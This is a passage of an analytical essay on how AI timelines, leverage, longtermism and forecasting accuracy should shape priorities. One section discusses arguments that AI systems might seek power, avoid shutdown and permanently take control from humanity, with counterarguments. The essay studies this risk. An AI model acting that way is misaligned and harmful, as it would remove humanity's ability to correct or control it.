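*Timelines to what?* applies this kind of calculation to a master's degree in public policy. A student would be enrolled from January 2027 to December 2028, and would then have 40 per cent more impact per year until the end of 2036, after which the degree would make no difference. If she assumed that transformative AI would arrive at the end of 2033, her total impact by then would be the same with or without the degree, because five years of work at 1.4 times the impact equal seven years of work without it.

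The essay replaces the single date with a distribution of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, because some of those decisions will come before the technology arrives and some after. The share for each period comes from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The essay gives work before 2029 three times the leverage of work in the following eight years, because fewer people will be involved and it is easier to foresee which companies and politicians will matter.

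| Period | Share of important decisions | Assumed leverage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13 |

Without the leverage column, the degree wins narrowly, by 63 (1.4 × (25 + 20)) to 60 (15 + 25 + 20). With it, starting work at once wins by 90 to 63. According to the essay, the multipliers may be totally wrong, since they come from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey. But the degree loses if leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times the later level, so the exact figure hardly matters. The assumed benefit of the degree matters more. If the degree doubled her impact instead of multiplying it by 1.4, the two choices would tie even at the threefold multiplier.

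Forum commenters have made much bolder guesses about both quantities. One thought that impact falls about tenfold for each extra decade before AI arrives, mainly because many more people will be working on the problem by then. That is a discount rate of about 26 per cent a year. Another thought that people can gain roughly ten times as much leverage by building up skills, organisations or movements, which would offset a decade of that decline.

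### Forethought's three scenarios

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill made a more detailed attempt in a rough note for Forethought in January 2026. They compared three possible timelines, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and set aside how likely each one is.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies probably builds transformative AI first. AI then improves very rapidly, while most governments and industries have barely begun to use it. The safety community is rich from its investments but can't spend most of the money in time. In the 2035 scenario, China has a substantial chance of leading, society has had a decade to get used to capable AI, and progress after automation is probably slower. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had nearly twenty more years to learn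 than in the 2027 scenario, though it may have fewer good opportunities left.

Taylor and MacAskill divide impact into two kinds. Takeover impact comes from reducing the risk that AI seizes control, and equals that reduction multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Trajectory impact comes from improving a future without a takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. It equals the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

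To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, they assumed that nearly all its expected value lies in the very best outcomes, and that four things must go right to reach one. They guessed the probability of each, assuming the ones above it in the table go right, and multiplied the four probabilities. The table shows Taylor's guesses and, for comparison, the product of MacAskill's.

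| If no AI takeover happens | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| No major failure of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Taylor's product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| MacAskill's product | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

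(They give Taylor's last product as 0.14, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.16.) On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth about 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Someone working on takeover risk should therefore focus on 2027 only if she could reduce the risk by that much more there. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could do this. They doubt that funders could, because large sums are hard to spend well in a hurry, and suggest that funders focus on dates nearer 2035. For trajectory work they tentatively recommend 2045, because a takeover is less likely on that timeline and so the improved future is more likely to happen.

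The table looks more precise than it is. Most of the difference between the scenarios comes from the third and fourth rows, whose numbers Taylor and MacAskill call "illegible guesses". They also assume that extreme concentration of power is much more likely if China leads than if the United States does (50 per cent versus 10 to 20 per cent in MacAskill's version). They say they could easily have reached a different ranking with a slightly different model or on another day, and that the method matters more than the numbers.

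The method does correct the common mistake of arguing that early AI is more dangerous and so deserves more effort, without asking what the rescued future would be like. But researchers also need to weight leverage by probability before using it to set priorities. Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by 2 percentage points if automation comes in 2027, and by 1 point if it comes in 2035. Using Taylor's products, her leverage is 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 in the early case and 1 × 0.27 = 0.27 in the later one. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely, weighting by probability puts the later case ahead, 0.54 to 0.42.

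### Delaney's reasons on both sides

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists further considerations without quantifying them. In favor of acting on shorter timelines, he cites neglect, predictability and the ease of changing course later. In favor of longer ones, he cites serial work and says that many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. He also thinks advocates of regulation might do better to plan for a government more receptive than the Trump administration.

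Two of his reasons can conflict, depending on how dangerous AI is. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI comes early, with a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, and an 80 per cent chance that it comes late, with a 5 per cent risk. The total risk is 8 + 4 = 12 per cent, and two-thirds of it comes from the early case, so someone trying to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate there. But if early AI would almost certainly end in disaster whatever anyone did, effort would achieve more in the later case, where the outcome is still open. Two people with identical timelines can therefore prioritise different cases because one is much more pessimistic about the danger.

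On balance, Delaney finds the reasons for shorter timelines a bit stronger and suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which a planner thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will have arrived. On Kokotajlo's distribution in March, that was early 2029. On Ord's, it falls somewhere in the early or middle 2030s, which leaves room for a five-year project. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic and accepts that in theory people should weigh their impact across every timeline, but it is still useful for someone who has to pick one date.

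### Hedging against early arrival and betting on it

A planner who hedges gives scenarios where AI arrives early somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. This differs from betting on early arrival, which means putting nearly everything into those scenarios and losing heavily if AI comes later.

Suppose a community has 100 people, the chance of early AI is 30 per cent, and returns diminish as in Cotton-Barratt's model. The best way to hedge is then to split people between the early and later cases in proportion to probability × leverage. If leverage is equal, 30 people should work on the early case. If leverage is twice as high in the early case, the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7 and about 46 people should work on it. Leverage would have to be 21 times as high in the early case to justify assigning 90 people to it.

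Lintz himself wrote that even a 30 per cent chance of AGI within four years could justify making that case a top priority. This is a sensible hedge, but it doesn't justify heavily discounting slow work, because at those odds a four-year project still keeps at least 70 per cent of its value.

Hedging is easier for a community than for one person. Delaney suggests that people already working at leading AI companies or in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is. Taylor and MacAskill describe similar differences between kinds of work in a note for Forethought. Detailed plans using today's safety techniques are most valuable if transformative AI comes soon, while a strong safety community in China would take years to build and would matter more later.

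Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sets a stricter test. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. In his view, a good plan can't need more time than that, but it also can't assume the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback. This test is fair for a government or a whole field, but too strict for an individual whose colleagues cover the other possibility.

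Betting on one date has drawbacks besides the neglected projects. Ord warns in his essay for Forethought that people who become known for one date may lose their credibility when it passes, and damage other people's credibility too. Many outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, although it was meant as an illustration. Ord also thinks someone who takes longer timelines seriously will be less willing to compromise her values to please the current leaders of companies and governments.

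### How a slower pace would change the odds

S(t) depends partly on what people do. Lifland and colleagues assumed in their forecast that nobody would slow development substantially, and they published it with a call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A planner who thinks such a slowdown might happen needs to adjust their figures. If she accepts a 50 per cent chance of expert-level AI before 2028 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, her overall chance is 0.7 × 50 = 35 per cent.

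Short pauses add little time for long projects such as writing a book. AI companies suspended parts of their training and testing for a few weeks in 2026. On Ord's figures, even a two-week halt to all progress would raise S(5) only from 80 to about 80.1 per cent. A short pause may still make a particular system safer.

A lasting change of pace would matter far more. Tao Lin, whose forecast of late 2027 is about 1.3 years away, wants companies to cut the pace of research to about a quarter, according to Free Press Journal. If every developer did so and progress slowed in proportion, 1.3 years would become 5.2 and his date would move to around the end of 2031. In general, if progress runs at a fraction c of its former speed, the new survival probability is:

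S_slow(t) = S(c × t)

The fast forecaster from earlier had an S(5) of 0.2. If his S(1.25) is 0.5, slowing progress to a quarter of its pace raises his S(5) to 0.5 and makes a five-year project worth two and a half times as much. If he gives the slowdown a 30 per cent chance, his S(5) is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29. The formula is optimistic, because some developers might refuse to take part, and those that took part might keep accumulating chips and catch up quickly when the restraint ended.

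One forum writer accepts that some people should prepare for a world with a long AI pause, but sees less reason to hurry. If the pause happens, there will be time to do the work then, and if it doesn't, the work is wasted. The writer would rather have many more people try to bring the pause about. Waiting makes sense for work that people can begin and finish during a pause. But a pause may last only two or three years, and inspectors who could verify an international agreement would have to start training before anyone signed it.

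## Whether distant effects can be predicted and last

A planner might care about people in the year 3000 as much as people today and still not know how to help them. The effects of her work may fade long before then. They may last but do harm when she expected them to help. Or she may know what would help but have so small a chance of achieving it that trying seems unreasonable. These objections apply with most force to strong longtermism.

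### The case for strong longtermism

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, argue that in many situations the most important feature of an action is its effect on the long-run future, even if the long run starts only a hundred years from now. They begin with the size of the future. Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, or ten million centuries. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting that long, with ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is:

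0.001 × 10 million × 10 billion = 100 trillion

The estimated number of future people is more than 10,000 times the number alive today, even without counting people who might live on other planets. Greaves and colleagues add that when something happens makes no moral difference, and that few people work on the long run. If so, even a slight improvement in humanity's prospects could outweigh anything a planner might achieve in the next few years.

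Some longtermists accept that nobody can predict the long-run value of most actions, but they think there are exceptions. They compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls back and forth on the grass but stays put if it drops into a hole. Extinction is like a deep hole because it is permanent, and survival is like a shallower one because it tends to last but can still end. A planner who makes extinction less likely can therefore expect a lasting effect without forecasting the politics of the year 3000.

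Their figures suggest that such work is cheap. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. A reduction of one in two million, multiplied by 100 trillion people, is equivalent to saving 50 million lives at $400 each. If £1 billion spent on AI could lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, whereas the best health charities save about four lives with that sum.

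For people who don't think it would be bad if future generations never existed, Greaves and colleagues point to other lasting states, such as irreversible climate damage and the values of AI systems, since these systems could outlast any machine by copying their code. They also say that a donor who finds nothing worth funding yet could pay for research or save the money.

### When effects fade

Steering the world into a lasting state is worth less if a later event may undo it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models how much less. He imagines a charity with $1 million to spend either on public health in poor countries or on reducing the risk of extinction. The health programme produces about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending the money on extinction risk slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists in a thousand years, and he counts only the benefits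 after that point.

Two kinds of event could cancel the difference the grant makes. A civilisation that survives the first thousand years might still destroy itself later, or, if humanity dies out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt), so r acts like a discount rate.

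If people never settle other star systems, the expected value of the grant is:

p × E × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

If they do, the value of civilisation grows as they spread, and the expected value is the sum over all future years of:

p × [E + V × n(t)] × e^(−rt)

The number of stars within reach, n(t), grows roughly with the cube of time, because settlers travel in every direction at once.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
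|---|---|---|
| p | Added chance that a civilisation exists in 1,000 years | 2 × 10^−14 |
| E | Value on Earth each year | 6 billion years of healthy life |
| V | Value around each settled star each year | 300 million years of healthy life |
| n(t) | Stars settled by year t | Settlers leave in a thousand years and travel at a tenth of the speed of light |
| T | When life becomes impossible | 500 million years on Earth, 100 trillion among the stars |
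| r | Yearly rate of cancelling events | A wide range |

Tarsney deliberately chose a very low value for p, the amount by which a $1 million grant raises humanity's chance of survival. He assumed that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, that chance would rise by at least one percentage point. The grant buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he set p at two trillionths of one percentage point.

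The next table gives the value of the grant as a multiple of the health programme's.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | With space settlement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |

With space settlement, the grant beats the health programme if r is below about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years. Without space settlement, r has to be below about 0.000000012, or one event in 83 million years. Tarsney considers the first threshold plausible and the second extremely demanding.

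The second result is sensitive to his cautious estimate of p. If $1 million could cut the risk by one in ten billion, and civilisation in the solar system became a hundred times as valuable as it is now, the grant would be the better option at any rate below 0.6 per cent a year, even if nobody ever left the solar system. He also expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions and values than for survival, since other people can undo a reform or achieve it later without help. Someone who drafts AI law should therefore not use the persistence figures for extinction.

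### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Nobody knows the true value of r, the rate of cancelling events, so a planner should average over the possibilities, as Weitzman did with discount rates. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of space settlement below one in a thousand, or to put the chance that r is one event per million years or lower, if settlement happens, below one in a thousand. Multiplying these two minimum probabilities gives a one-in-a-million chance that the grant is worth 47 million times as much as the health programme. That possibility alone makes the grant 47 times as valuable on average.

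He then adds small chances of very fast spacecraft and of "Dyson spheres", structures that capture most of a star's energy and could power vast numbers of simulated minds. These additions raise his estimate of the grant's value to at least 160 billion times that of the health programme. Nearly all of that value comes from possibilities he considers remote. One reviewer of the paper thought the chance of Dyson spheres or very fast travel might be as low as 10^−1000, which would make their contribution negligible.

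In philosophy, fanaticism means letting minuscule chances of huge benefits decide everything. Tarsney worries that the advantage of the long-term grant could depend on a combination of events with a probability of 10^−18 or less. He still concludes that the problem of fading effects is "not fatal" to longtermism. The case for longtermism may depend on accepting such tiny probabilities, but it could instead rest on plausible though uncertain facts, such as a low rate of events that would cancel the effects. He tentatively thinks that even someone who rejects fanaticism should probably prioritize preventing extinction when that has the highest expected value.

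Probabilities can be small for different reasons. The figure for p is tiny largely because $1 million is a tiny share of a thousand years of human labour. A voter in a national election also makes a tiny contribution, and few people call voting fanatical. A tiny probability that Dyson spheres will ever exist is different, because if they are impossible, no number of extra donors will help. A planner can reasonably accept odds that are small because the contribution is small, and still refuse to stake a budget on Dyson spheres.

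### When the direction is unknown

The philosopher James Lenman argued that most consequences of any action are unforeseeable, so anyone who judges actions by their results seems to have almost no idea which actions are best.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) distinguishes simple from complex versions of this problem. In a simple case, a woman holds a door open and delays a stranger by ten seconds. The delay could change which child he later has, and one of that child's descendants might start a war. But letting the door close might also lead to a war. She has no reason to think either outcome more likely, so she can assign them equal probability and the two possibilities cancel out. Greaves argues, against Lenman, that cases like this are harmless.

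In a complex case, there are specific reasons to expect lasting effects, and they point in different directions. For example, a researcher might be deciding whether to publish a technique that makes AI models follow instructions more reliably. Publishing it could prevent accidents, speed up AI development by making models more profitable, or help an authoritarian government use the models to watch its citizens. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so she can't assume that they cancel out.

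Suppose a decision-maker can say only that the chance of a good outcome is between 40 and 70 per cent. If a good outcome is worth +100 units and a bad one −100, the expected value of acting is anywhere from −20 to +40, so she can't use it to decide whether to act. Tarsney's model doesn't help, because he assumes that she can assign a precise probability to each outcome.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The boundary does look unclear, since someone who thought long enough could probably find a faint reason to expect one war rather than the other. But wherever the boundary lies, having a faint reason in a trivial choice is much less troubling than having strong reasons on both sides of a major one.

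Even the asteroid example has this difficulty. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad notes that leading writers on extinction, including Ord, think research on deflecting asteroids is a bad idea. Miners and armed forces would probably use the technology too, and they might be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. Greaves and colleagues may be right that survival lasts and is worth having, but a donor also has to know that a particular project makes survival more likely.

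### What it is worth to make one century safer

Thorstad's main argument grants that people can reduce the risk of extinction and that survival is good. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which he develops further in *High risk, low reward*. Every century that humanity survives is worth v. The chance of extinction in each century is r, which now stands for a risk per century and never changes. The expected value of the future is:

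v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r)/r

If humanity gets through this century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again. Survival is therefore worth v + v × (1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk reduces it from r to (1 − f) × r, so it raises the chance of survival by f × r. The value of the project is:

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

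The level of risk cancels out.

| Risk per century | Value of surviving this century | Added survival from halving this century's risk | Value of halving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | 10 points | 0.5v |
| 2% | 50v | 1 point | 0.5v |
| 0.2% | 500v | 0.1 points | 0.5v |

When the risk is higher, a project removes more danger, but the future it protects is shorter by the same factor. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would gain only the value of one century.

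This is still a great deal by ordinary standards. With ten billion people alive at a time, removing a tenth of the risk would be worth 100 billion years of life. But a project that removed one trillionth of the risk would be worth about one year of one person's life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might be better.

We can apply the same model to the asteroid system. If the total risk stays at 20 per cent a century, surviving this century is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives. A reduction of one in two million then saves 25,000 lives instead of 50 million, and the cost rises from $400 to $800,000 a life. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a century, the cost would be $4,000 a life, close to what the best health charities spend to save one.

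More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk, but they raise it least for people who think the risk is high. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50v when the risk is 0.2 per cent a century, but only 0.5v when it is 20 per cent. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are about 50,000v and 4.5v. Even a project that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only 0.56v at a starting risk of 20 per cent.

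These results matter for strong longtermism, which *High risk, low reward* defines as Greaves and MacAskill do. The view is that in today's most important decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. If extinction risk is high and stays high, reducing it may not meet that standard.

### Whether the danger will pass

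Many people who think the risk is high also expect it to fall. They believe humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", having learned to destroy itself before learning to control its technology, but will be fairly safe if it survives the next few centuries. If they are right, preventing a catastrophe this century would protect a very long future.

Thorstad adds this to the model by assuming that the risk is 20 per cent in each of the first N centuries and then drops permanently. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

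| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

For a later risk of 0.1 per cent, Thorstad gives a value of 160 centuries in one passage, but his formula and table give 16. The larger values require a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. He compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

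Extinction risk may fall because humanity may become wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, as people do when they grow up. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a 2,000-fold drop in risk, from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people began to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, its reason to prevent extinction would grow only twentyfold. For India or China, with over 15 per cent each, it would grow less than sevenfold.

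Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument one of the best. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk of extinction may rise for some time and then fall towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while pessimists attribute it to new technology, and that safety research can itself be dangerous, as research on deflecting asteroids can be. The model also assumes that societies spend their resources optimally, but each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others.

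Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six for total existential risk. A hostile AI or an engineered disease that reached everyone on Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars too. Settling other star systems might give better protection because they are so far apart, but not for many thousands of years.

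Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that advanced AI will end the danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under one authority that can manage every other risk. This may be the most important argument for people who work on AI. But the worldwide government MacAskill described, with an AI-enforced constitution, would be such an authority, so establishing it could create a new lasting danger even as it ended the existing one.

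None of these arguments makes a time of perils probable, but a planner who maximises expected value doesn't need it to be. If she gives a 1 per cent chance to the best case in the table, that case alone adds 1.6v, sixteen times what she would gain if the risk never fell. Thorstad's criticism therefore has the most force for someone who is nearly certain the danger will last, or who won't base decisions on unlikely cases. Tarsney, who keeps the risk constant in his own model, calls the time of perils plausible but highly speculative. He notes that people a century ago could hardly have imagined the dangers that worry us most today.

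### Doubts about power-seeking AI

Longtermists often name AI as this century's largest existential risk. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions one of the two main arguments for that belief. On this argument, power helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals will seek it and may permanently take control away from humanity.

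Thorstad replies that agents don't pursue everything they would find useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To cause a catastrophe, AI systems would have to want power so much, or care so little about people, that they would accept humanity's permanent loss of control to get it.

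Thorstad doesn't think anyone has shown that this is likely. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. Many of the known cases in which a system learned the wrong goal involve very simple programs, such as one that collected keys but didn't open the chests it was supposed to open. Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved that, in a technical sense, most possible goals favour keeping options open, which can mean avoiding shutdown. Thorstad answers that counting possible goals doesn't show which ones training will produce.

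The distinction between finding power useful and seizing it at any cost is a good one, but the GPT-4o example is weak evidence. It shows that a model can recognise the right answer to a hypothetical question, but not how a more capable system would act during a long task with real opportunities to gain power. A gap in the argument for a risk also doesn't show that the risk is negligible.

Thorstad argues that if AI is less dangerous than longtermists believe, they lose what many of them consider their best opportunity to improve the far future. Work on poverty, health or climate change then becomes relatively more attractive.

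Suppose, in the simple model, that AI carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction per century and all other causes together carry another 10 per cent. Removing a tenth of this century's risk from either source is then worth 0.05v. If the risk from AI is really 1 per cent, removing a tenth of it is worth 0.009v, while removing a tenth of the other risks is worth 0.09v because the future is likely to last longer. A longtermist who became less worried about AI would therefore have more reason to work on other extinction risks, such as engineered pandemics, before considering poverty.

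### The Collingridge dilemma

Predicting a technology's effects is difficult even for planners who aren't concerned with the far future. In a 1980 book on the social control of technology, David Collingridge observed that people can change a technology easily while it is new, but can't yet tell what will need changing. By the time its harms are obvious, companies, laws and habits depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is the motor car. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought that the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads.

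The standard for identifying AI agents shows how the two sides of the dilemma interact. The committee can revise its specification on three dates. A good revision gains 10 units and a bad one loses 10. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Year of revision | Chance that the revision is good | Cost of making it | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 2028 | 80% | 3 | 3 |
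| 2031 | 95% | 12 | −3 |

The best date in the table is 2028, when the committee knows more and websites don't yet depend heavily on the specification. But the committee could also spend 1 unit in 2026 making the specification easy to replace. If that cut the cost of a revision in 2031 to 3 units, the expected gain would be 9 − 3 − 1 = 5, more than at any date in the table.

Since nobody can foresee every effect, Collingridge favoured technologies that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. This also partly addresses the problem Ord calls nearsightedness, because an early decision does less damage if later, better-informed people can reverse it.

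Flexibility has drawbacks, though. Companies may not adopt a standard they expect to change. It also makes lasting benefits harder to secure, because a rule that is easy to correct is usually easy for an opponent to abolish. Preventing extinction avoids this conflict better than most work does, since survivors can still change their minds. And planning to correct mistakes later doesn't help if a technology's first serious failure is irreversible.

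### Which objections matter within thirty years

The rate at which effects fade matters over any period, but much less over a few decades than over longer ones. The table shows the chance that a change is still in place, assuming it has the same chance of ending each year.

| Yearly chance of ending | After 5 years | After 30 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 4% | Practically zero |
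| 1% | 95% | 74% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 97% | 37% |

A planner who wants to affect the 2050s needs a change with about a 1 per cent chance or less of ending each year. Some laws and technical standards may be that durable. A rule about one kind of AI model may be more likely to end in any given year, in which case its benefits have to come early.

Fanaticism, in which tiny chances of enormous benefits dominate decisions, hardly arises over a thirty-year horizon. A project can help at most billions of people in that time, and a 10^−18 chance of saving ten billion lives is worth a hundred-millionth of one life. A planner can ignore such chances without changing any of her decisions.

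Most of Thorstad's argument also concerns later centuries. At a constant extinction risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity has about a 94 per cent chance of surviving the next thirty years, so the risk reduces the expected value of a benefit that arrives in 2056 by only about 6 per cent. That benefit is the same whether the time of perils ends in two centuries or fifty centuries. Thorstad allows that some efforts to prevent extinction may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today.

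Complex cluelessness remains a serious problem. In 2022, for example, a planner had specific reasons to expect that American chip export controls would slow Chinese AI at first but strengthen China's chip industry later. Expert forecasts of politics and economics lose much of their accuracy within about five years. But people can observe at least some of the results over these periods. An official who decided in advance which signs of a growing Chinese chip industry would count against the policy could check for them every year and change the controls before 2035.

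## What early work on distant technologies has achieved

Enough time has passed to check several attempts to foresee or prepare for events ten or more years away. The evidence, scored forecasts and a few historical episodes, bears on two premises of the case for a longer horizon: that work begun now can change later outcomes, and that some of that work fails if people leave it until the problem is close.

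### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts of ten years or more are, and found that it is hard to learn much from past attempts. Many were too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which did not define "reliable". Few forecasters gave probabilities, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time had claimed to be 50 or 90 per cent sure. Hardly any forecasting exercises included a simple method for comparison, such as extending the current trend, so it is hard to tell whether an accurate forecast took skill or was just easy to make.

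Some of the precise forecasts were close. A 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion for the world's population in 2000 was about 4 per cent too high. A 1972 forecast of carbon dioxide levels in 2000 was 380 parts per million, and the true figure was about 370. But both quantities change slowly, so extending the existing trend in a straight line might have been as accurate.

Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of at least 400 long-range forecasts, but its scoring was flawed. The study scored every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, someone predicted that 55.2 per cent of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 per cent, which most people would call a near miss. The study marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already reached 55 per cent in 1985. In the notes that Open Philanthropy published with the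 review, Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

The same notes reconsider a well-known finding by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected thousands of political and economic forecasts from experts in the 1980s and 1990s. The experts' accuracy fell only slightly on longer-term questions, although people often cite Tetlock as showing that it falls towards chance within about five years. It had little room to fall, because the experts were never very accurate about politics. Their probabilities missed the true frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points on short-term questions, mostly one or two years ahead, and about 16 on longer-term ones, usually three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from roughly 16 to 13 per cent.

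### Forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

A few of Tetlock's questions were about events up to 25 years away, and the last came due in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, and also how likely various borders were to change. Some respondents specialised in the subject, and the others were well-educated generalists.

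Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with two simple rules. The first always predicts no change, and the second gives every country the same probability, equal to the true share of cases that changed, which nobody could have known at the time.

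| Question | Share that changed | No-change rule | True-share rule | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
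| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grow with distance partly because more things change in 25 years than in five. Dividing each score by the true-share rule's score for the same period gives a fairer comparison. The nuclear specialists' error was about a third of the rule's at ten years and half at 25, so they lost some of their advantage over the rule but kept a good deal of it. On borders, where specialists did no better than anyone else, the error rose from about 64 per cent of the rule's to 88 per cent, so most of the advantage over the rule had gone.

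The specialists were good at distinguishing countries that were likely to declare nuclear weapons from those that weren't. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the declarations that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

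Those three countries account for every nuclear declaration in the data, so the result depends on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, the period was fairly calm, and people spent only about a minute on each country. The specialists also gave nuclear war within ten years an average chance of 5 per cent, while the generalists gave it 13 per cent. No war came, so the specialists scored better on that question too. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, with 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73.

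Two findings are useful to anyone planning decades ahead. Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. People also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates, and most of those whose five-year estimate was 10 per cent or more didn't raise it enough for longer periods. If an event has a 10 per cent chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

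### A newer test on technology

Forecasts about technology have done less well, even over about three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent.

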